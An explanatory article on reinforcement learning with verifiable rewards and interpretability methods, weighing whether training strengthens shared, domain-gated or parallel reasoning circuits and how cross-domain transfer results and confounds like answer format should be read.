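# Shared, domain-gated or parallel reasoning circuits: three hypotheses about reinforcement learning and how to test them

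## Reinforcement learning, circuits and the tools for examining them

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks every attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make successful kinds of attempt more common. The method works well for mathematics and science questions with known answers, logic puzzles, and programming exercises with test cases. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes RLVR as a standard approach to the training that follows a model's initial training on text.

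A domain is a class of problems with its own training data and checker. RLVR makes models better in all the domains just named, but researchers disagree about whether it changes one reasoning circuit that every domain uses, common circuitry that domain-specific signals switch on and off, or a separate circuit for each domain.

### How the training works

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of openly released models. Developers had usually scored answers with a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a program that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Others had already used the same idea to train models, basing rewards on matching answers in mathematics and on the results of running code.

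In each round of training, the trainer picks a question and has the model write several answers, with enough randomness in the choice of words that the answers differ. A checker scores each answer. In the simple case that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, a correct answer scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0. How the checker works depends on the domain. For mathematics problems, the Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), required the model to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a rule could compare it with the known result. For code, DeepSeek's checker ran the program against test cases. After scoring, the training procedure raises the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it, as *COPO* (2025) describes.

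How hard the procedure pushes on an answer depends on a number called its advantage. For *n* answers to one question, with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of answer *i* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁, …, rₙ) / (standard deviation of r₁, …, rₙ)

This group-relative advantage is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older algorithm, PPO, needs an extra network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer should do. GRPO instead uses the average score of several attempts at the same question, which requires far fewer computing resources.

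DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only 1 of the 16 is correct, its advantage rises to about +3.87, so a rare success on a hard problem is reinforced much more strongly. Wu and colleagues use a version that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which reduces this difference. If all 16 answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing, as *RePO* (2025) points out. The signal therefore comes from problems that the model solves only some of the time. The GRPO objective also limits how much a single update can gain by changing an answer's probability, and it penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

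Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage, whether it is part of the key step in a correct solution or just a stray "so". The formula also doesn't refer to the model's internal parts. Training changes the weights wherever a change makes the rewarded tokens more likely, and only experiments can show whether that happens in the same place for mathematics and code.

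Those experiments depend on which problems the model was trained on. A single-domain run trains a base model on problems from one domain, scored by that domain's checker. The result is a specialist, a checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) that has had reinforcement learning in that domain only. A mixed run draws problems from several domains and scores each with its own domain's checker, but all of them update the same weights. Wu and colleagues did both kinds of run, using five domains: mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and the use of software tools. Their mixed run drew 25% of its problems from mathematics, 22% each from science and coding, 19% from instruction following and 12% from tool use.

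Specialists trained on one domain each are more useful to an experimenter than a model trained on a mix of domains. Two specialists trained from the same base model with the same recipe differ only in their data and in random variation between runs, so a difference larger than repeated runs would produce suggests an effect of the domain. Mixed training produces a single set of changes, with no indication of which domain caused each one.

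### Heads, MLP blocks and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, and for each token it keeps a long vector of numbers, which begins as a code for the token itself. Every layer then adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The stream itself computes nothing, but whatever one layer passes to another goes by way of it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after layer *l* is

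hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (output of the layer's attention heads) + (output of its MLP block)

Attention heads move information between positions in the text by reading from the stream at one token and writing to it at another. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block computes new values from the numbers at each position separately. In some models, such as DeepSeek-V3, a layer can have several alternative sub-networks, called experts, instead of a single MLP block. A small router selects which experts process each token.

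Because the stream is a sum, each component (an attention head or a whole MLP block) contributes a separate term, which an experimenter can measure, delete or replace. A component's output also stays in the stream until a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 5 can directly affect an MLP block in layer 30. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models with only 234 to 1,188 components each.

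A circuit is a set of such parts, and the connections between them, that together cause a given behaviour. Suppose a model working on a mathematics problem has just written 17 × 24 = 418, which is ten too many. One head carries information about 17 and 24 to the end of the line. An MLP block at that position responds when the written product does not match the factors, and a head in a later layer raises the probability that the next word is "Wait". The three parts and their connections form a small circuit for checking an intermediate result. Although this circuit is invented, DeepSeek described its model re-examining earlier steps in its solutions, often using the word "Wait".

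To locate the parts of a circuit, researchers commonly run the model on two nearly identical inputs, such as a multiplication with the correct product and the same one with a wrong product. They copy one component's activity from one run into the other and measure how much the output changes. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that most current methods explain how a model produces one particular token. A worked solution can be thousands of tokens long, so researchers have to assemble what is called "the reasoning circuit" from many findings, each about one point in a solution.

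### Features and sparse dictionaries

A component is a coarse unit. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, but examining them individually is of limited help because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons.

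A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that stands for something. Any single feature may involve many neurons, each a little. The usual way to find features is to train a sparse dictionary, which rewrites the activity **x** at a given moment as

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + f₃**d**₃ + …

Here **b** is a constant, each **d** is a direction (an entry in the dictionary), and each f is how active that entry is. The dictionary has many more entries than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried up to 131,072 entries for a layer of 512 neurons. Endless combinations of so many directions would add up to the same **x**, so learning a useful dictionary requires a further constraint. The dictionary is learned by a small network called a sparse autoencoder, and its training penalizes activity so that it uses only a few entries at a time.

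In the multiplication example, the dictionary might contain a feature that is active whenever a written value conflicts with the steps before it. A researcher would label it "error in an intermediate result", but the label is a guess until someone changes the feature and sees the behaviour change with it. Even then, Barez and colleagues warn, the model may have other, undiscovered representations of the same concept.

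### Four families of test

Diffing compares a model before and after training to find what changed inside it. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, liken it to programmers reviewing only the lines of code that changed since the last version. Diffing can compare the weights themselves or, as *Diff Mining* (2026) defines the term, representations and circuitry. One tool for comparing representations is the crosscoder, a single dictionary of features that covers both models. Each feature has one direction in the old model and one in the new, and their relative lengths show whether it belongs to both models or mainly to one. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) works in the opposite direction, building the difference out of interpretable pieces and then measuring how much of the trained model's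 performance they recover. To look for the checking circuit, an experimenter would give the base model and the mathematics specialist the same faulty multiplication and look for a feature that is stronger in the specialist. They would then give the code specialist a program with a wrong intermediate value to see whether the same feature is also stronger there. But a feature can grow in training without affecting any answer, so diffing mostly supplies candidates for the other tests.

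Ablation removes a part's contribution and measures the damage. The experimenter sets the part's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and runs the rest of the model. If the MLP block in the example matters for checking, the model should leave 418 uncorrected more often without it. The most informative measurement is the effect of the same ablation on the code problem. Removing almost any part of a network does some harm, so the experimenter needs a control. Li and Subramani ablate a random set of other components, equal in number and with the same mix of heads and blocks. Only damage beyond what this control causes is evidence about the circuit.

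Merging and grafting work on the weights. Subtracting the base model's weights θ₀ from a specialist's weights gives its task vector τ, a complete list of what training changed. Merging adds several task vectors to the one base:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …)

where λ sets how strongly the changes apply. Grafting moves a whole task vector, or selected trained parts, from one model into another. An experimenter could copy just the changes in the three checking parts from the mathematics specialist into the code specialist, and count how often the recipient then corrects a wrong value in a program. A failure would be hard to read, since the transplanted parts may depend on others that stayed behind. Both procedures normally use models with a common base, so that each entry in a task vector refers to the same weight in all of them.

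Steering changes the model's activity while it runs, without changing its weights. The experimenter adds a direction **v**, the steering vector, to the residual stream h at a chosen layer with strength α, so that h becomes h + α**v**. The vector can be a dictionary feature, or the average difference between the model's activity just before it corrects an error and just before it passes over one. The experimenter would take a vector from mathematics, use it to steer the model through the programming problem, and see whether corrections become more frequent and whether they land on the actual errors. Frequency alone isn't enough, because a steered model could write "Wait" after every line without checking its work any better.

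### Why the answer matters

Mathematics is convenient for studying reasoning models because the problems are short and the answers are easy to check. But much of the work people want to rely on these models for involves production code or long agent tasks that use tools such as a browser or a terminal. Barez and colleagues caution that an intervention that works in one setting may fail in another.

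Suppose a developer builds a monitor that works on mathematics, raising an alarm whenever the error-checking feature is active but no correction follows. If agent work uses the same circuit, there is good reason to expect the monitor to work there too. If agent work has its own circuit, the monitor may miss repeated uncorrected errors, and its operators may take the lack of alarms to mean that there are no such errors. The case is more awkward if signals switch a shared circuit on and off, because the monitor would then read the right feature but use an alarm threshold from mathematics that is wrong for agents.

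If mathematics and code share a circuit, a developer who edits it to fix a fault in mathematics will also change the model's behaviour in code, for better or worse. Li and Subramani list model editing and safety interventions among the applications that assume circuits are modular, meaning that a developer can alter the circuit for one task without changing the others.

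## Three hypotheses and what each says happens during training

The question of whether mathematics and code share a circuit combines two questions. The first is whether the model uses the same parts to solve an equation and to write a program. The second is which parts reinforcement learning on mathematics changed, and whether training on code would have changed the same ones. The answers can differ, and inferring one from the other causes much confusion.

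### The parts a domain uses and the parts training changes

A domain uses a part if disabling that part makes the model worse at the domain's problems. Training changes a part if its weights differ between the base model and the specialist.

In the invented circuit that catches the error in 17 × 24 = 418, training on mathematics could leave the MLP block unchanged but alter an earlier head so that more information about the factors reaches the block. The model would then rely more on the block, even though none of the block's weights had changed. If training on code altered a different head that feeds the same block, the two specialists would share no changed parts but would still use the same checking circuit.

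Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, found something like this in real specialists. They trained one 4-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, code, question answering and creative writing, and in each layer listed the 10% of MLP neurons that had changed most. For every pair of domains, the average Jaccard overlap of these lists (the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in either) was below 0.19. They then listed the 10% of neurons that were most active on each domain's problems. For mathematics and question answering, that overlap was 0.515. These two domains therefore share about two-thirds of their most active neurons, while any two specialists share, on average, less than a third of their most changed neurons. Ding and colleagues write that low overlap between edits "does not imply functional independence". However, high activity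 is only a rough sign of use, since a neuron can be active on all kinds of text without affecting any answer.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reports evidence from interventions, but it concerns a fault rather than a reasoning skill. Models often drop a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one ("I think the answer is B"). In three models, resetting eight attention heads to their hint-free outputs reversed 69% to 92% of these switches, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. So the models use those heads when they switch answers. But when the researchers copied the base model's query and output weights for such heads into an assistant model, it followed hints about as often as before.

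The final stage of RLVR did make two of the models more responsive to hints, but much of that change came from attention in layers below the heads that read the hint. Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between each model and its pre-RLVR checkpoint in six layers just below the first of these heads. For hints that suggest an answer, the swap moved each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level of responsiveness. RLVR therefore seems to have changed the input to an existing circuit.

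Conversely, the specialists could show the same change but use different circuits. This would happen if training in either domain changed the same early part of the model, making it write longer solutions, and the extra length gave separate checking circuits for mathematics and code more chances to act.

### The hypotheses

Under the shared-circuit hypothesis, all reasoning domains use the same circuit, and training in any domain strengthens it for all of them. The strengthening may happen inside the circuit or in components that feed into it in every domain. The hypothesis is wrong if disabling the circuit that mathematics depends on does not particularly harm performance on code, or if mathematics training makes the circuit more effective only on mathematics problems.

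Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) come closest to this view in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, where they describe a "compact, task-agnostic set of features". However, they trained on mathematics alone, and a set of features is not a full circuit. *REASONING GYM* (2025) infers "shared underlying reasoning mechanisms" from test scores, without examining the model's internals. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) treats the weight difference between a model after reinforcement learning and one after supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) as a "domain-agnostic skill direction". This claim is about changed weights and does not establish which parts of the model each domain uses.

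Under the domain-gated hypothesis, domains share machinery, but a domain-specific signal, the gate, controls whether and how strongly it acts, or what it responds to. Mathematics training can open the mathematics gate, strengthen the shared machinery, or both. This flexibility is a risk because researchers could invent a gate to explain almost any pattern of scores. A signal therefore counts as a gate only if it differs between domains and changing it alone changes how strongly the machinery acts. If no change to any signal that differs between domains has this effect, the hypothesis fails.

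*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* takes a view similar to the domain-gated hypothesis, but its "when" refers to moments in a solution, not to domains. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion outside reinforcement learning. It studies models' tendency to reuse material from the prompt and concludes that the type of relation in the text mostly modulates a shared component.

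Under the parallel-circuits hypothesis, training in each domain builds or strengthens that domain's own circuit. Both specialists might write "Wait" before correcting an error but use different circuits to do it. The hypothesis covers only the parts that do the reasoning, because a model has to read the words of the problem in every domain and so some parts will be shared. It is wrong if disabling the circuit used for checking in mathematics harms checking in code about as much as it harms checking in mathematics. Ding and colleagues offer the closest thing to an argument for it. They find that training targets "largely distinct local neuron subsets", but they place those edits on routes that the reasoning domains share.

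### A toy model

The hypotheses are easier to compare with numbers. The following model is an illustration, and its values are invented:

score = 20 + 40 × gate × strength

The model gets the 20 points from recall and guessing, without its reasoning machinery. Strength measures how well the machinery works, and the gate, a number from 0 to 1, measures how far a domain switches it on. Before training, both domains have a gate of 0.5 and a strength of 1, so each scores 20 + 40 × 0.5 × 1 = 40. The model is then trained only on mathematics.

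| What mathematics training changes | Mathematics score | Code score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40 | 40 |
| Shared circuit: strength rises to 1.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Domain-gated: the mathematics gate opens to 0.75 | 50 | 40 |
| Parallel circuits: the mathematics circuit's strength rises to 1.5 | 50 | 40 |

The last two rows are identical. Benchmark scores cannot distinguish an opened gate from a separate circuit, because the two differ in whether the model uses the same circuit for code as for mathematics.

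The case is harder when training strengthens common machinery that code barely activates. Suppose the code gate is 0.1, so code starts at 24, and mathematics training raises the common strength to 1.5. Mathematics rises from 40 to 50 as before, but code rises only from 24 to 26. On most benchmarks that gain would be indistinguishable from noise, so anyone looking at the scores would conclude that the training had done nothing for code.

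With the code gate forced to 0.5, code scores 40 in the base model and 50 in the trained one. The 10-point difference is the improvement that the closed gate had hidden. With parallel circuits, code's own circuit would have stayed at strength 1, and code would score 40 in both models. The base-model run is essential because someone who forced the gate only in the trained model would see code rise from 26 to 50 and might credit training with the whole increase, although opening the gate adds 16 points even before training.

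Multiplying a gate by a strength has a precedent in theory. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analysed networks in which gates multiply the signal along each pathway. One of these networks had to connect seven input domains to seven output domains through a shared middle layer. Every task used the middle weights, but only some tasks used any given set of input or output weights. The middle weights therefore learned faster, and the network handled input-output combinations that were not in its training data.

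Saxe and colleagues call this an "implicit bias towards shared representations". It is a reason to expect shared circuits after pretraining or after a run that mixes domains. It is weaker evidence about specialist models, because a run on one domain has no signals from other domains to add up. The researchers also set the gates in advance, so their result doesn't show that a network would learn such gates.

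The toy gate works like a volume control, but a real one may also change what shared parts respond to. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models facts about which arrows exist in a small graph, then asked about one arrow or another. In two of the models, adding a vector to an early layer switched which fact the model read, although the written instruction and the weights stayed the same. The same later heads then responded to a different fact and affected the parts after them differently, so a signal can evidently gate shared parts in this way. However, the experiment used only questions about tiny graphs and didn't test whether reinforcement learning creates or moves such signals.

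### The rival: existing skill and new formats

All three hypotheses assume that training changes how the model reasons. A rival account is that training mostly elicits skill the base model already has, or teaches it to present answers in the expected form. This idea is older than RLVR. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities from pretraining. Those abilities remained, and a few further training steps could bring them back.

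Much of the argument for elicitation rests on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem on 10% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 32 is 1 − 0.9³², or 97%. Training that raises the rate to 60% therefore produces a large gain at one attempt but a very small one at 32. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that RLVR often produces this pattern. Wu and colleagues also found it in the models in which they had combined training from five domains. These models beat the base model at one attempt, but on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, all of them were indistinguishable from it at 32.

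Limited evidence from inside models points the same way. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) attributes the gains to changes in the final distribution over outputs and finds that internal representations of arithmetic errors remain largely unchanged. This finding covers one kind of representation in one domain. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training follows a nearly straight path and amplifies lines of reasoning that already dominate in its earliest stages.

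According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward programs, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that the training algorithm amplified the Qwen model's existing tendency to reason in code. Another is that the model had memorised benchmark problems, since it could complete 54.6% of them when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The question is still open, but anyone who finds a "reasoning circuit" in a Qwen model after training should check whether random rewards strengthen it just as much.

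The more mundane possibility is that training changes how the model formats its answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. On one science question, a base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put a B in a box. Both were right, but a scoring program that accepts only boxed answers marks the base model wrong. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, scoring programs copied from public code showed an average gain of 22.5 points on multiple-choice tests outside the training domain. The gain was 4.0 points with a program that accepts either format, so 82% of the apparent gain came from format. On a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, almost none of the gain came from format.

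In the toy model, learning the format raises the constant. If the constant rises from 20 to 30 while the gates and strengths don't change, mathematics and code both score 50, the same score they would get with a stronger shared circuit. Broad transfer is therefore poor evidence for a shared circuit until someone has rescored the answers.

Elicitation is compatible with all three hypotheses, because the skill that training brings out could already sit in one shared circuit, behind gates, or in several separate circuits. Opening the mathematics gate from 0.5 to 0.75, for example, is a case of elicitation. Elicitation conflicts instead with the claim that training builds new mechanisms.

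The best evidence that training sometimes does build something new comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). They trained a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language of symbol replacements, in which they could check every step, and then rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol. The hardest problems could not be solved one step at a time within the length limit. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems, and none in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

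In the recorded steps, training first strengthened single replacements. From about iteration 5,000, the model increasingly merged several replacements into one valid shortcut, a kind of step absent from its pretraining data. By about iteration 12,500, these shortcuts outnumbered single steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues then had Qwen3-4B simplify logic circuits. Again, the trained model could produce compressed solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024. That is hard to explain by elicitation alone, although they still describe the base model as supplying "weak procedural ingredients".

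The two camps may disagree less than they appear to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving simple steps is enough to make long solutions newly reachable. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It succeeds about once in 44,000 attempts, and has only a 2% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it succeeds on 21% of single attempts. This can be described as improving an existing skill at single steps or as creating a new ability to solve whole problems. A claim that RLVR "only elicits" existing skills therefore needs to specify whether it is about steps or whole problems.

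### Why mixtures are likely

Different hypotheses could hold for different reasoning sub-skills within the same model, since some sub-skills are useful in more places than others. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained a model on games and compared the patterns in its written reasoning in games with those in mathematics. Working through cases one by one appeared at 72% in games and 71% in mathematics, while calculating expected values fell from 78% to 28%. These rates would fit a shared circuit for the first skill and a gated or separate one for the second, although patterns in text can't show which circuits the model uses. Within deduction alone, *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) found specialised heads and many that serve several sub-tasks, including some that act as hubs where information comes together.

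Whether training in two domains conflicts can also depend on the layer. Ding and colleagues compared the directions of change in neurons that had changed strongly in both the mathematics and the question-answering specialist. On average, the changes opposed each other in layers 3 to 6 and agreed in layers 14 to 21. A single average for the whole model would have hidden this difference.

The answer may also depend on the domains compared. Wu and colleagues found that mathematics, science and code reinforced one another, while the weight changes for instruction following and tool use were nearly orthogonal to the rest. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) suspect that reinforcement learning elicits existing skills in domains common in pretraining data and teaches new skills in rarer ones.

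A single training run can both strengthen existing features and produce apparently new ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes many features that training amplified, plus 13 whose association with reasoning was undetectable in the first few checkpoints and clear by the end. The paper interprets the 13 as behaviours built from scratch, which goes a little too far because a feature can exist but be too weak to detect. Still, the two groups did develop differently.

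An experimenter therefore has to attach each hypothesis to a named sub-skill and a range of layers, such as "error checking in the middle third of the model". The same model can also appear to have shared circuits when analyzed by block and parallel circuits when analyzed by neuron. In one model, Li and Subramani found 17 components common to the circuits for all six of their tasks, and 14 of these were whole MLP blocks. Two tasks count as sharing a block even if they rely on different features inside it. When the researchers looked at single neurons instead, the circuits were much more specific to each task.

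## What transfer of test scores between domains can show

Finding out whether two domains share a block or a neuron requires access to the model's internals, but measuring transfer between them requires only test scores. The experimenter trains one specialist per domain from the same base model, tests each on every domain, and records how many points each score rose. The results form a matrix with training domains as rows and test domains as columns. Real matrices contain two patterns. In one, a specialist improves on every domain, as all specialists would if the domains used one circuit and nothing else affected scores. In the other, a specialist improves only on the domain it was trained on, as all would if each domain had its own circuit.

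### Mathematics improves whatever the training data

Cheng, Hao and colleagues built such a matrix from GURU, their collection of about 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and tables. They trained Qwen2.5 base models of two sizes on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. Mathematics, code and science scores rose after training in other domains, but scores in logic, simulation and tables rose little unless the model had trained on that domain.

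Part of this division between domains may be due to the difficulty of the tests. Within mathematics and code, easier tests such as MATH500 improved readily with training in other domains, while harder ones such as AIME improved much less. The tests with the lowest starting scores, including a logic test and a simulation test, improved very little.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, ran a smaller version with Qwen3-4B-Base and 5,000 training problems per domain. Their logic problems were "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which each character always lies or always tells the truth. Their science test was GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The table gives gains in percentage points between the first and last training steps.

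| Trained on | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Every kind of training raised the mathematics score by about 20 points. The logic score rose from about 21% to 98% after training on logic data, but only to 30% after training on mathematics data.

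Small differences in the table mean little. After one training step the four models should be almost identical, yet their MATH500 scores ranged from 36.4% to 41.8%, a wider spread than the gap between mathematics and logic training in the first column. In the science column, GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, but the model started at about 10% and reached only 19.6% after mathematics training. A model that scores below chance probably often fails to give an answer that the scoring program can read, so this 9-point gain is poor evidence of better scientific reasoning.

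### Mathematics and code in different base models

Transfer between mathematics and code varies with the training problems, the test and the starting model. In *Falcon-H1R*, Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on millions of worked solutions. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised its AIME 2025 score from 79.6% to 83.1% and its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 64.6% to 68.6%. Training on code alone raised the LiveCodeBench score to 70.8%, but the AIME score fell slightly to 79.2%. The LiveCodeBench gain from mathematics training was thus about two-thirds of the gain from code training.

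These are the best scores observed in each run, which inflates all of them, and AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 3.5 points is about one problem. A third run, on science, barely changed even the science score, so that row of the matrix can't show whether gains from science training transfer to other domains.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found that training on mathematics could lower a model's code scores. When they trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on CountDown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, its average on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises, fell from 67.5% to 29.6%. Training on competition-style mathematics lowered the average to 60.6%, but HumanEval rose from 70.1% to 82.0% while MBPP fell from 64.8% to 39.2%. General damage to a code circuit should have lowered both scores. A difference in prompts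 is a likelier cause, since Li and colleagues put three worked examples before each MBPP problem and none before the HumanEval problems. On the instruction-tuned version, CountDown training lowered the code average by only about two points.

Training on the same competition mathematics raised the base model's puzzle average from 9.1% to 24.1%. Most of the gain came from Zebra, a set of logic-grid puzzles, where the score rose from 0.3% to 21.5%. Code training raised the Zebra score to 31.2%, close to the 34.6% from training on similar puzzles. The instruction-tuned model scored 31.5% before any reinforcement learning. When almost any training brings a model up to roughly that level, a likely explanation is that the base model couldn't present its solutions properly.

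Even the direction of transfer can depend on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Qwen's score on a planning test rose from 54.3% to 66.1%, while Gemma's fell from 69.3% to 65.0%. On a tool-use test, Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7% and Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. A transfer matrix therefore describes the effect of one recipe on one model and does not establish how the domains themselves are related.

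### Other causes of transfer and how to control for them

Format is the most common alternative explanation for apparent transfer. Lyu's rescoring, described earlier, removed most of the apparent transfer in several 7-billion-parameter models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports the same effect within mathematics. Training on grade-school word problems raised MATH-500 accuracy by 13 points when only answers in the trained format counted, but by 3 points under lenient scoring. The wording around the question matters just as much. After Li and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model on knights-and-knaves puzzles, it scored 73.2% on MATH-500 with the prompt template used in training and 1.8% with Qwen's usual template.

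Format can also lower a model's score when its reasoning has not worsened. In one tool-use problem that Cheng, Huang and colleagues examined, the mathematics-trained Qwen model began with the correct call, then invented further interaction and repeated the call, and the grader marked the response wrong.

Lenient scoring catches some of this, but a format-only reward is a stronger control. The experimenter repeats the training run with the same problems and the same number of updates, but rewards the model only for putting an answer in the right place. Lyu cites an experiment in which a reward for producing a box, whatever was in it, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 13.8 points. That was about half the gain from rewarding correct answers. The quantity of interest is then

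specific transfer from A to B = (gain on B after training on A) − (gain on B after format-only training on A)

If code training raised that model's MATH-500 score by 16 points and format-only training on the same code problems raised it by 14, reasoning would need to explain only the remaining 2 points. This subtraction is approximate, since a format reward may also prompt the model to reason more carefully, but it helps avoid crediting the training domain with gains that any training would produce. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with responses scored by a reward model, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as RLVR on mathematics did. These gains do not by themselves show that chat and mathematics share a reasoning circuit.

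Answer length is harder to control because training changes it differently in each domain. In the GURU runs, mathematics and science training lengthened answers, while code, logic and table training shortened them. A tight output limit favours models that give short answers.

In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B separately on games, mathematics and code, then tested the three specialists and the base model on the same 3,100 reasoning problems. The ranking depended on the token limit. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the games specialist scored 63.5%, the mathematics specialist 62.3%, the code specialist 59.0% and the base model 56.0%. With limits of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, the mathematics specialist led. Games training also cut the share of answers that ran into the 32,000-token limit from 22.6% to 6.5%. That 16-point drop is more than twice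 the accuracy gain, so finishing more answers could account for the whole gain. But mathematics and code training also reduced cut-off answers, so finishing more answers cannot explain on its own why the specialists differ. A fair comparison uses a limit at which every model finishes nearly all its answers, and then compares attempts of similar length on the same problem.

Some transfer comes from shared subject matter. A physics question may be mostly algebra, in which case a science gain after mathematics training reflects better mathematics. Domain labels can hide this overlap. Li and colleagues classify CountDown as mathematics, although it is largely a search puzzle, and training on knights and knaves raised the base model's CountDown score from 1.1% to 19.4%. Pairs with little common content, such as algebra and knights and knaves, make better tests.

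The gain may not depend on written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) compares ordinary training with training in which the model answers directly. On tasks where the written reasoning was neither verifiable nor important to the answer after training, the two methods finished about 5 points apart on average. The model may also have memorised the answers, which is how *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) explains the gains from random rewards mentioned earlier. Cheng, Hao and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on a new set of Zebra puzzles that they generated.

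Repeated runs with different random seeds show whether a gain is reliable. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that training a model to find counterexamples raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 13% to 65%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points over four seeds. The gain is repeatable, but supervised fine-tuning reached 55%, so most of the gain did not require reinforcement learning. The GlyphBench comparison has only one training run per domain. Its confidence interval for the 1.2-point lead of games over mathematics covers variation from the choice of test problems, not variation between training runs, so a second run could reverse the order.

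Pass@k helps show what kind of improvement transferred. After mathematics training, the Qwen model of Cheng, Huang and colleagues solved 25.8% of a set of competitive programming problems at the first attempt, up from 19.7%. Given 1,024 attempts, it solved 63.7%, compared with 63.1% before. Training had made it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. On BoxNet, a test of planning how to move boxes, the first-attempt score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and the score at 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

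The gain on one BoxNet problem is especially hard to explain as better formatting. The Gemma model never solved the problem in 1,024 attempts before mathematics training and solved it 749 times afterwards. The researchers compared an answer from before training with one from after. Both were in valid format, but the old plan delivered one of three boxes and the new one delivered all three. Gemma's average BoxNet score at one attempt still fell, from 9.1% to 7.3%, so a model can improve on some problems while its average declines.

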